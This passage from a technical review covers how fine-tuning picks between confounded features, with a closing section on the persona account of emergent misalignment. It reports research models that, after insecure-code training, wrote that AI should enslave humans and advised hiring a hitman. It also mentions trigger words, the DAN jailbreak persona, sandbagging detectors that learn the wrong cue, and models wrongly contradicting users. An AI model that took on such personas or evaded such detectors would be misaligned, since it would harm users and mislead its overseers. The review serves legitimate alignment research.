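The drop between the columns shows that the form of the sentence affected the answer. The drop was about as large in the 1-billion-parameter model, where accuracy on the training wording fell from 0.93 to 0.42. But it's not clear that the models were biased toward form over meaning. The sentences were so vague that their form was often the only clue to what the developer wanted. If a sentence states only that a person is associated with something, nothing except its form indicates whether the model should give the person's birthplace or occupation.

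The antonym result is better evidence, because the models gave the same answer even when the words implied the opposite relation. But random words reduced accuracy to 0.13 although the parts of speech stayed the same, so the models must have relied on some of the words too. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models stop relying on structure when a sentence is no longer fluent.

Shaib and colleagues also tested released models using instruction templates from FlanV2, a public dataset included in OLMo-2's fine-tuning data. On a tweet sentiment task, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 0.85 with synonym versions of "in-domain" templates and 0.48 with synonym versions of the others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, a template counted as in-domain for an example only if the model had already answered correctly with it. Any model whose accuracy depends on phrasing would probably show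 a drop under this definition, whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that the model had trained on FlanV2.

### Incidental patterns in post-training data

*Chunky Post-Training* gives more direct evidence about released models, because it includes tests on Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its post-training data. The researchers could look for an accidental pattern in the data, add it to unrelated prompts, and compare the answers with and without it.

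In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use sympy, a Python algebra package. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their content, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. It could not run the code, so it made up the results, which were often wrong.

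In another test, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which usually ask for answers like "YES" or "No". The rewritten questions did not ask for short answers, but Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, showed only minor changes, so the new style probably did not make the questions inherently harder.

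The researchers also changed the training data to test the cause directly. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false premise in questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" All of them share the same phrasing, so the phrasing and the false premise are confounded. After training, the model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained the model with fewer of these examples, or added similar questions with true premises, it denied fewer true premises and still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Removing a larger dataset that taught the model to push back against users also reduced denials of true premises, so the effect of the phrasing depended partly on unrelated training data.

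When a model's training data is private, researchers can only test its behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts. It also answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers tried dozens of similar rewrites and found no clear rule in the syntax or formatting, so they could not identify the feature that the model had learned.

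The researchers also ran an automated search for prompts that trigger such mistakes. Of the final 75 prompts for each model, 52% led Haiku 4.5 to wrongly contradict the user, compared with 9% for the larger Opus 4.5. Because the search selects prompts that cause failures, these figures are weak evidence of how often failures happen in ordinary use.

Added context weakened the effect. Tülu 3 denied fewer true facts when other exchanges came before the invention question, even ones on unrelated subjects. Examples of correct answers helped most, but even after ten examples of rejecting a premise, the model denied true facts less often than when it saw the question alone. Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, also greatly reduced the failures in Claude models.

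This is probably because the training examples were short questions with nothing before them. The lack of context was one more confounded feature, so the model may have learned to deny the premise only when a question has this phrasing and stands alone. The Claude models' system prompts also describe the desired behaviour in detail, which could explain some of the improvement. Either way, a developer who tests a model only with its full system prompt could miss a rule that still affects people who use the model without a system prompt.

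### Does more pretraining help?

More pretraining moves models towards meaning on average, but not reliably for any particular pair of features. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers a competition to pretrain language models on at most 100 million words, reports that the entries still mostly preferred surface features on Warstadt and colleagues' tasks. But one entry, ELC-BERT, had high positive scores, and on some pairs it scored higher than Llama 2, which had far more pretraining.

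*Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023) gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for two of the entries. When the training text increased from 10 million to 100 million words, BootBERT's score rose from −9.7 to 27.7 and ELC-BERT's from 29.4 to 47.2. ELC-BERT scored slightly higher with 10 million words than BootBERT did with 100 million, so architecture mattered about as much as a tenfold increase in data.

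A model that leans towards grammar on artificial tasks can still rely on surface features on ordinary datasets. *UNMASK* (2026) tested BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. Removing the word overlap between the sentences lowered the predicted probability of implication by an average of 15 percentage points. Both models relied on six such shortcuts, and BERT relied on three more. RoBERTa was pretrained on roughly ten times as much text as BERT, which may have removed a few shortcuts, but most remained.

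Larger models are not necessarily better either. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts in their prompts. The 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3 were trained on the same supervised fine-tuning data, and all three learned the accidental patterns that were measured. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

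Extractability may explain why the improvement is so uneven. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, the model's choice depended on how easy one feature was to extract relative to the other, and pretraining can make both easier. Extensive pretraining teaches a model to recognise false premises, but also LaTeX and the style of a data-extraction task. In the chemist example, both "carbolic" and the nineteenth century may be very easy for a current model to detect. In that case, knowing that the model has had a lot of pretraining is not enough to predict which feature it will follow.

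## Measuring which of two confounded features wins

When a model can easily detect both confounded features, predicting which one it will follow requires a common scale for comparing them. The 2026 Redwood study builds such a scale for 37 text features by testing almost every pair against each other in the same small model.

### The contests

Each feature has two values, such as Spanish and English, or confident and hedged. The features range from inserted words to the honesty of a passage:

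| Kind of feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surface | contains source code; full of exact numbers; remarks in parentheses |
| Style and voice | Spanish or English; confident or hedged; formal or casual |
| Structure | story or explanation; argues for a position; gives instructions |
| Content and behaviour | false claims; harmful advice; a medical subject; sycophancy (going along with a user's mistake) |
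| Triggers | the word "walnut" inserted once; a random string; all capitals; leetspeak (4 for "a", 3 for "e" and so on) |

The researchers could write passages for all four combinations in 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They used each of these pairs twice, which gave 1,326 contests. For language and code, for example, one training set contained Spanish code and English prose, and the other contained English code and Spanish prose. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

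Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, each with an assigned topic and an assigned value for each of the two features. The two classes drew on the same topics, so the topic did not reveal the label. For the medical feature, every topic had a clinical version and an everyday one, such as reopening a blocked artery and reopening a clogged drain. A short program inserted some features, such as leetspeak and the random string. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each passage for the two features separately.

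The researchers compared three kinds of classifier. The first was the fine-tuned model, which read a passage and a question asking whether the passage belonged to category X or Y. Training adjusted all the model's weights to make the right letter more likely. The other two were probes. One used the model's activations averaged over every token of the passage, and the other used only the activations at the "decision token", the last token of the full prompt, where the model is about to answer.

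### One number per feature

The researchers' feature difference, D(A, B), is the margin of feature A over feature B on the two-by-two grid. For example, a model might learn to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose. If its log-odds of X are +6 on Spanish prose and −4 on English code, its answers follow language in both cells, and D(language, code) is (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 nats.

The study's central claim is that each feature has a strength s, such that

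D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Adding the same constant to every strength does not change any prediction, so only the differences are meaningful.

The researchers fitted the strengths by least squares, which minimises the total squared error of the predicted margins. In an invented example, language beats code by 5 nats, code beats hedging by 3, and language beats hedging by 7. No three strengths fit these results exactly, because the first two margins imply that language beats hedging by 8. When there is one result for every pair, the least-squares strength of a feature is the sum of its margins divided by the number of features. Language gets (5 + 7) / 3 = 4, code gets (−5 + 3) / 3 = −0.67, and hedging gets (−3 − 7) / 3 = −3.33. The differences between these strengths give predicted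 margins of 4.67, 2.67 and 7.33, each a third of a nat off.

A fit like this could look good only because it has already used the results it predicts. The researchers therefore left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to all the other pairs, and predicted the missing margin. In the invented example, leaving out language against hedging gives a prediction of 8 nats instead of 7, which is slightly wrong about the size but right about the winner. The real results were:

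| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to held-out margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Held-out winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| When A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

If the contests were decided at random, the last row would be about 50%. The data contain very few loops, in which language beats code, code beats hedging and hedging beats language, although there could easily have been many. A single ranking therefore describes most of the results. The fit is not perfectly linear, because predicted margins diverge from measured ones when the difference is large, especially for probes. There may also be a practical limit to how large a margin can get.

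The researchers also checked whether simpler properties of the passages explained which feature won. Passage length predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did no better than chance, at 50%. A predictor based only on which words appear in the passages was right about 67% of the time. The researchers attribute this to features such as language and code, whose two values have very different vocabularies.

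Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, and both are visible throughout a passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest.

These strengths come from the outcomes of contests, so researchers can use them to predict the winner of a new pairing only if they have already ranked both features. To measure the strength of an unranked feature such as "carbolic", a developer would have to run it against several ranked ones.

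### Other models and other kinds of training

To check whether the rankings from the original small model hold for other models, the researchers repeated 100 of the pairs on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The probe rankings were almost identical to the original, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The fine-tuning rankings matched less closely, with correlations of 0.92 for Qwen3-8B, 0.87 for OLMo, 0.86 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, had the lowest correlation even though it is from the same family as the original. Model size may therefore change the ranking more than a different developer or pretraining corpus does, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

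Putting the passage and question into a chat format left the winner unchanged in 91 of 100 pairs. Most of the exceptions were close contests or involved the random string.

The researchers extended their test from cheerful and gloomy text to other behaviours, such as truthful or false answers and candid or sycophantic ones, using an earlier set of 21 features. On every pair with a clear winner, the behaviour followed the same feature as the classifier's label. Individual responses followed that feature about 90% of the time. The rate was about 92% when the trained behaviour was refusing requests, 80% when it was showing caution, and 78% when it was disclosing information. These figures exclude pairs without a clear winner, where agreement would presumably be lower.

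Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers instead of single examples. For well-separated pairs of features, the same features won under DPO as under ordinary fine-tuning, and the model followed them at almost the same rate. The ranking also held for a reward model, which scores answers for use in later training. When the better answers in its training data also differed in style, the style features that had won the labelling contests determined its scores.

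*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* found more difference between training methods. It compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents, with spurious correlations at 10% and 90% levels. The best method depended on the task. The two findings are compatible, because a training method can affect how much a misleading feature lowers performance without affecting which of two perfectly confounded features wins.

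Examples in a prompt were a poor substitute for fine-tuning. Over 32 pairs, the ranking from prompting had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning. The margins were roughly a sixth as large, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model could barely do the task from prompted examples.

### Activation size

A feature's strength would be more useful if a developer could measure it in the model before testing features against each other. The obvious predictor is how much the feature changes the model's activations. For language, the researchers subtracted the average activations on English passages from the average on Spanish ones, keeping the other feature balanced so that its effect cancelled. The size of this difference predicted a feature's strength well for probes, even for odd features like the random string and leetspeak. Linear classifiers should behave this way, since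 each feature's influence grows with the square of its size, as in the logistic regression example.

Fine-tuning was harder to predict. The rank correlation between feature strengths in fine-tuning and activation differences was 0.63 when the researchers averaged the differences over the passage, and 0.85 when they measured them at the decision token. Triggers were much stronger in fine-tuning than expected from their averaged activations. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. If the trigger "walnut" changes only the activations at its own position in a 200-token passage, averaging divides that change by 200, but a fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that one token when it answers.

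"Carbolic" is a similar feature, so an averaged probe would probably underestimate how strongly a fine-tuned model relies on it. Lovering and colleagues avoided much of this problem by updating the whole model when they measured extractability. A decision-token probe should do better than an averaged one. In three of the other models, decision-token probe results correlated with the fine-tuning ranking of Qwen3-1.7B at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for averaged probes. A developer could therefore get a reasonable estimate without fine-tuning, and possibly from a different model.

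More generally, a small activation difference may mean only that a feature is complicated. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that, in networks that had learned easy and hard features together, the easy feature dominated the activations. It attributes the gap partly to networks learning hard features later, and partly to the number of ways a network can represent them. For example, a network could compute the exclusive-or of two inputs by combining simpler operations in at least two different ways.

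The strength of a feature also depends on the layer. In probes, language was strong in the early layers and strongest near the end, but fell sharply in the middle. Whether a passage argues for a position showed the opposite pattern, rising almost to the top in the middle layers. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI stayed near the bottom in all layers.

### Naming the intended feature

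The simplest way to make a model more likely to learn the weaker feature is to name that feature in the training prompt. For numerical density, the researchers told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. They compared the result with that of a neutral prompt of the same form.

Naming moved fine-tuned models towards the named feature in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of a pair and a named feature. It also helped in most cases where the named feature had been losing, which are the ones a developer would care about. Some of the strongest features lost ground when named, probably because a feature like leetspeak already wins so clearly that it has little room to gain. (Inoculation prompting, a related method, names a harmful behaviour during training to keep it from appearing elsewhere.)

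Naming a feature hardly affected the averaged probe, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced every token in it. The researchers conclude that naming a feature changes the model's answer without changing how the model represents the passage. This is another reason a probe on an unchanged model can mispredict which feature the model will learn in fine-tuning.

### Exaggerating the weaker feature

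A developer might also make the intended feature more obvious in the training data. The researchers did this for the 33 features that vary in degree. To intensify lying, they made every sentence false. One passage states in a flat tone that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides and that the Mediterranean rises six kilometres every Tuesday.

In the test of emotional tone against lying, a classifier still labelled this passage "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, and labelled a gushing but accurate passage about the human skeleton "emotional" by 10.4 nats. The average margin in favour of emotional tone is 8 nats, or odds of about 3,000 to 1.

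Across 380 pairs, intensifying the losing feature moved fine-tuned models towards it by 3.7 nats on average. The shift was largest in near ties, at 6.7 nats, and reversed the winner in 58% of those pairs. In well-separated pairs it was only 2.2 nats, too little to overturn a lead of 10 to 30 nats. Probes moved by 0.22 nats on average, and the winner changed in only one of 663 contests.

### Counterexamples and a third cell

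Counterexamples break the correlation between the two features, while naming and exaggeration leave them perfectly confounded. The researchers labelled passages from the two conflict cells according to the weaker feature and added these counterexamples to the training set. For both fine-tuning and probing, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not on their share of the training set.

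Marty and colleagues' compression account would explain this. The rule based on the stronger feature predicts every ordinary example correctly and loses bits only on the counterexamples. If it loses c bits on each of k counterexamples, the total loss is about kc, however many ordinary examples there are. The weaker feature's rule gives the shorter total description once kc exceeds the extra bits needed to describe that rule. With 200 extra bits and a loss of 5 bits per counterexample, the switch takes about 40 counterexamples, whether the dataset has 1,000 examples or 100,000. If this account is right, the percentages that Warstadt and colleagues found for RoBERTa apply only to training sets of about the same size, and a larger set might need a smaller percentage of counterexamples.

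Errors can make a model switch features during training, as happened with a small network in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments. An easy feature matched the label 65% of the time and a hard one 90%. Before training, a probe could already decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, and the network learned that feature first. As training continued, it learned the hard feature and relied less on the easy one. Under perfect confounding, the easy feature makes no errors, so there is no similar pressure to switch.

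The Redwood researchers also added all the passages from one conflict cell and kept the other for testing. A developer who wants the model to label passages by whether they are code, instead of by language, could add Spanish prose with the label Y. The training set then contains Spanish code (X), English prose (Y) and Spanish prose (Y), so the rule "Spanish" no longer fits. The rules "code" and "code in Spanish" both still fit, and they disagree only on English code, the remaining cell.

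Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 nats. The models then classified the fourth cell correctly in 69% of the 663 pairs. They failed systematically when the stronger feature's original lead exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying, and the extra cell barely helped when the competing feature was leetspeak or another change to the whole text. Some of the failed models may have learned a combined rule like "code in Spanish", which could fit all three training cells perfectly. A developer who can collect examples from both conflict cells should therefore use both.

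### Ties and reversals

The strength model predicts a margin near zero when two features are equally strong, but fine-tuning often produced a model that used neither feature rather than some of each. In about 40% of near-tie runs, the model confidently gave the same letter for almost every input, with accuracy no better than chance, even though either feature would have been enough to solve the training task.

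A bias towards one letter cancels out of the margin, so the margin can't distinguish a collapsed model, which always gives the same letter, from one that balances the two features. Testing the model on new passages from the training cells tells them apart, because a collapsed model gets half of those passages wrong.

The winner sometimes depends on which values of the two features occur together, which is a harder problem for the theory. A model trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when it was trained to tell confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it learned confidence. The two features are the same in both cases, so fixed strengths would predict the same winner each time.

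The winner also depended on the arrangement when sycophancy was paired with hedging or with remarks in parentheses, and when argumentative structure was paired with an inserted string. These reversals were exceptions and occurred almost only in fine-tuning. They were more common when the two features had correlated activations, but some correlated pairs showed no large difference between arrangements. The researchers found no conclusive explanation. For now, a developer who has tested one arrangement of two features can't assume the same feature will win in the reverse arrangement.

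Within each contest, a model may follow the winning feature more decisively in one conflict cell than in the other. This difference is smaller, with a median of 1.3 nats, and neither the features' strengths nor the overlap between their activations predicted which cell would have the larger preference.

### Weak safety features

The weakness of lying, harmfulness and sycophancy matters because developers train classifiers to detect these behaviours. Suppose every sycophantic answer in a training set responds to a user seeking validation. The classifier may learn to detect such users instead of sycophancy, and miss sycophantic answers to everybody else. A similar problem could affect a detector for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Real examples are hard to find, so a developer might generate artificial ones, and the detector might learn to recognise only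 how they were generated.

The researchers repeated the safety contests on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. After fine-tuning, every safety feature was stronger than in the small model. Harmfulness gained a lot and the others gained less. They were still mostly weak, but naming the feature in the prompt worked well for all of them at this size, including lying. Probes improved less. A developer who cannot remove a confound from safety data therefore has more options with a fine-tuned classifier than with a probe, if they know which feature to name.

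### More than two features

The chemist's answers confound four features, and real datasets can confound many more. In a test with six features, the ranking from pairs did not carry over straightforwardly, so the feature that is strongest in pairs may not win in a larger group. Probes and fine-tuned models also agreed less than they had on pairs, by an amount that depended on the layer the probe used. This seriously limits forecasting from pairwise contests, because a developer rarely knows that only two features are confounded.

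Real correlations are also usually imperfect. In the sentence-pair dataset that *UNMASK* examines, the three measures of word overlap applied to between 26% and 89% of training examples. Overlap only about tripled the odds of the "implied" label. The dataset therefore contains many counterexamples to the overlap shortcuts, yet both models still relied on overlap. The Redwood strengths apply to perfect confounding, and the researchers list imperfect correlations in existing data as future work.

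### How far to trust the results

A human chose the experiments and wrote them up, while AI systems did most of the work of running them. The researchers rate the project slightly below the rigour of a progress report from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Nobody reviewed the code in detail, but the researchers checked the experimental designs, ran an automated reviewer, and confirmed that the code reproduced the headline numbers. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall story.

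The author worries most about the generated passages. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 might write false passages in a recognisable style, and a classifier could then learn the style instead of the falsehood. Sonnet's check would not catch this, because the passages would still have the right feature values. Agreement between models doesn't rule it out, since they were all given passages from the same source. However, the high transitivity makes it unlikely that the main ranking is just noise.

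The 37 features also omit a speaker's nationality, era and profession. Some are related, such as whether the text is in Spanish or English, contains dates, has a medical subject or uses specialist jargon. But a passage can mention 1850 without sounding as though it was written then, and a patient can write about medicine. The planted word "walnut" matches "carbolic" much better than any of these features matches the chemist's nationality, era or profession.

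An experiment on biographies comes closer for profession. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a probe that Marks and colleagues trained on averaged activations from a small language model, Pythia-70M, to recognise profession from data in which gender and profession were perfectly confounded. On test data without the correlation, the probe was 63% accurate, while one trained on unbiased data reached 93%. If half of the test biographies were conflict cases and the biased probe got all the others right, it followed profession in only about 26% of the conflict cases and gender in the rest. The activations contained enough information to identify profession, but gender was the stronger feature. Even here, the profession belongs to the person described in the text, not to an implied speaker whose behaviour the model might adopt.

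## When the feature is a kind of speaker: era, nationality, politics

Nationality, era and profession describe the person writing, unlike a planted word such as "carbolic". A language model learns a lot about writers during pretraining, because knowing who wrote a letter or a forum post makes the next words easier to predict. Some researchers therefore think that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's estimate of who is answering. On this view, a model trained on the chemist's 300 answers doesn't have to choose between nationality and era, because it can learn a kind of speaker of that nationality and era.

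### A mixture of speakers

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write this view as a formula. The probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x is

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x),

where the sum runs over personas p, the kinds of speaker the model can imitate. P(p | x) is the weight of a persona on that prompt, and P(y | x, p) is the probability that this persona would give that answer. In a pretrained model the weights depend heavily on the prompt. A question about software security brings out an engineer's voice, and a child's question a teacher's.

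Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that narrow training has broad effects because it shifts the weights of a model's personas on every prompt, including prompts far from the training topic. Suppose a nineteenth-century French persona has a weight of 0.02 when the model is asked "Who governs your country?" This persona would answer "Napoleon III" 90% of the time and no other persona ever would, so the model gives that answer 1.8% of the time. If fine-tuning on chemistry raises the weight to 0.7, the model gives that answer 63% of the time, even though no training example mentioned governments and the persona itself hasn't changed.

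Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift if the model treats each training example as evidence about the speaker. A persona's weight after n examples is proportional to

P(p) × P(y₁ | x₁, p) × P(y₂ | x₂, p) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, p),

which is its prior weight times its likelihood, the probability it gives to all the training answers. Say persona A has ten times the prior weight of persona B, but B makes each example 1.2 times as likely as A does. The odds of B against A are then 0.1 × 1.2ⁿ. They reach 0.89 after 12 examples and 1.07 after 13, so B overtakes A at the 13th example. After 300 examples B leads by more than 10²² to 1.

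A starts 3.3 bits ahead, and its lead shrinks by 0.26 bits with each example. Marty and colleagues' compression formula has the same trade-off, with a long description in place of a low prior.

A small advantage per example therefore overwhelms almost any prior. A French chemist of 1850 fits the 300 answers much better than a French baker of 1850, so the baker quickly becomes improbable. But a present-day assistant that imitates such a chemist whenever the subject is chemistry fits the answers exactly as well as the real chemist, so fine-tuning doesn't change the odds between those two from what they were after pretraining.

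Real fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule only loosely. Developers often train on the same examples several times, and the learning rate affects how much each one changes the model. In a LessWrong comment on the persona selection model, one reader argues that fine-tuning usually gives each new document more weight than a pretraining document. The 13th example in the calculation therefore doesn't necessarily correspond to the 13th training step.

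### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this idea to chat assistants. They named the idea and collected the evidence for it, but don't claim to have invented it. They compare a language model to an author whose characters include the one users talk to, which they call the Assistant.

According to the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each later training example, an input x with an output y, raises the weight of the hypotheses that predict y and lowers the weight of those that predict something else. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. A developer can forecast what an example will teach by asking what sort of character would say y in response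 to x.

This accounts for the bird-name result, because people who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century. Another experiment from the same earlier work involved the Terminator, a robot that hunts people in the first film, set in 1984, and protects them in the second. Researchers trained a model to respond like the protective version. When they told it that the year was 1984, it behaved like the murderous one. Both "be protective" and "be the Terminator" fit the training data, but only the second rule predicts this change.

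Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment that trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Descriptions of the speaker had taught the model how the speaker behaves, just as the speaker's own answers would.

The theory's creators say they aren't claiming that the Assistant is a single coherent character or that the model always stays in character. They consider it an open question whether personas explain everything an AI assistant does.

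### Insecure code and the teaching frame

Emergent misalignment is the best-known evidence for the speaker account. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security hole and no comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also produced text saying that AI should enslave humans, and suggested hiring a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

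The eight questions make the effect look more common than a broader set would. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% for the same kind of training on a wider set of 48 questions.

Betley and colleagues then changed what the code implied about the speaker. In one control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on secure code, or models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not just the content of its messages.

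The formula shows why it should matter so much whether the user asked for insecure code. If a saboteur would put a security hole in half of its answers to ordinary tasks and a helpful programmer in 5%, each insecure answer favours the saboteur by 10 to 1. Even if the helpful programmer started with a million times the weight, the saboteur would overtake it on the seventh example. But if the user asks for insecure code and both would supply it, say, 90% of the time, their relative weights don't change.

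Another of their datasets contained only number sequences, which GPT-4o had generated under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned". The researchers then removed the instruction from the dataset. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, were frequent. Models trained on these sequences also gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when a question's format resembled the training data. So even after fine-tuning, how strongly the new persona appears depends on the prompt.

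Fine-tuning on insecure code also misaligned a base model, which has had pretraining but no assistant training. This fits the idea that the personas come from pretraining. The model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task to see the misalignment.

Nadaf did not reproduce the teaching-frame result on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf sampled 400 answers per model and found 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the version framed as teaching. If anything, the teaching version led to more misalignment, but misalignment was rare in both cases, so a real difference would have been hard to see.

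Nadaf also measured how the very first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code pushed harder towards misaligned answers than the teaching version did on 69% of 75 prompt groups. But the extra push was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and a step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than either. The implied intent makes a small difference in this model.

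### Looking for the persona inside the model

Nadaf contrasts the speaker account with an alternative in which fine-tuning changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. Broad misalignment would then be a side effect of training that involves no inference about who is speaking.

One way to tell them apart is to look for the persona before fine-tuning. Nadaf had the original model read the same responses after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Nadaf did this separately in four subjects, including code and sport. The resulting sets of directions had an average overlap of 0.51, where random directions would score 0.0008 and identical ones 1.

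Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that a shared representation exists before fine-tuning and that broad misalignment depends on it. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not separate the persona from the task.

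The two accounts also make different predictions when a fixed amount of bad advice covers more subjects. Bad advice on four subjects suggests a bad adviser, whereas bad advice about medicine alone could come from someone who merely doesn't know medicine. Nadaf found that spreading the same amount of data over four subjects increased broad misalignment by more than simply merging the separate effects would explain.

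Other groups have found similar representations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those related to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and this text sometimes names the new speaker. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the reasoning of models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" and "DAN", a character users had invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

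Vetter and colleagues also found that human-written harmful documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas instructions and responses made from the same content did. The speaker account can explain this, because a response is evidence about the Assistant and a document is evidence only about its own author. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar difference with milder material. Training on liberal or conservative conversations changed a model's behaviour on a separate gender-bias task. Training on documents about subjects like factory farming changed the sentiment it expressed when asked directly about those subjects, but not its behaviour on other tasks.

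Harmful fine-tuning may do more than select a persona. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it can also damage the model's ability to tell personas apart. When misaligned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when the same question was repeated in the same role. In one large model, the internal differences between personas also spanned fewer dimensions than before. Reweighting an intact set of personas wouldn't cause these changes, so some broad harmfulness could come from damage to the personas themselves.

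### Economics answers and political views

Political leaning is a useful test because a harmless dataset can imply it. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry and academic, and a reasonable economist could defend them. They mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

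They then asked about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment, holidays and food. A language model scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Across the subjects outside economics, the average shift from the original model was −0.186 after right-leaning training and +0.168 after left-leaning training. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

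Judges from three other companies gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, and so did forced-choice questions that needed no judge. The shift was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, at −0.04 and +0.09. Training on the "balanced" answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so a developer can't assume that balanced data will leave a model's politics unchanged.

More typical business data had almost as large an effect. A set of 62 practical finance questions produced about three quarters of the original shift in each direction. Fifty answers about workplace policy, which tended to explain individual complaints in terms of systems and structures, moved the model left by 0.152.

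On the speaker account, right-leaning economics answers suggest a right-leaning economist, who would also have views on prisons. The outputs partly support this. The right-trained model engaged with racist claims about IQ when a question presented them academically, but resisted conspiracy theories, as a professor with such views might. Rewriting the same answers in an assistant's usual chatty style weakened the effect, which makes sense if that style is evidence for the ordinary Assistant. In a presentation of the study, Graham and colleagues say that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, but add that they don't really know the mechanism.

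Another of their results fits less well. They asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose the "right-coded" option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time, the right-trained model 54%, and the left-trained model 42%. Imitating a conservative economist presumably wouldn't make a model turn right more often. The researchers suspect that a shallow association between words caused the shift, especially since choices between east and west didn't change.

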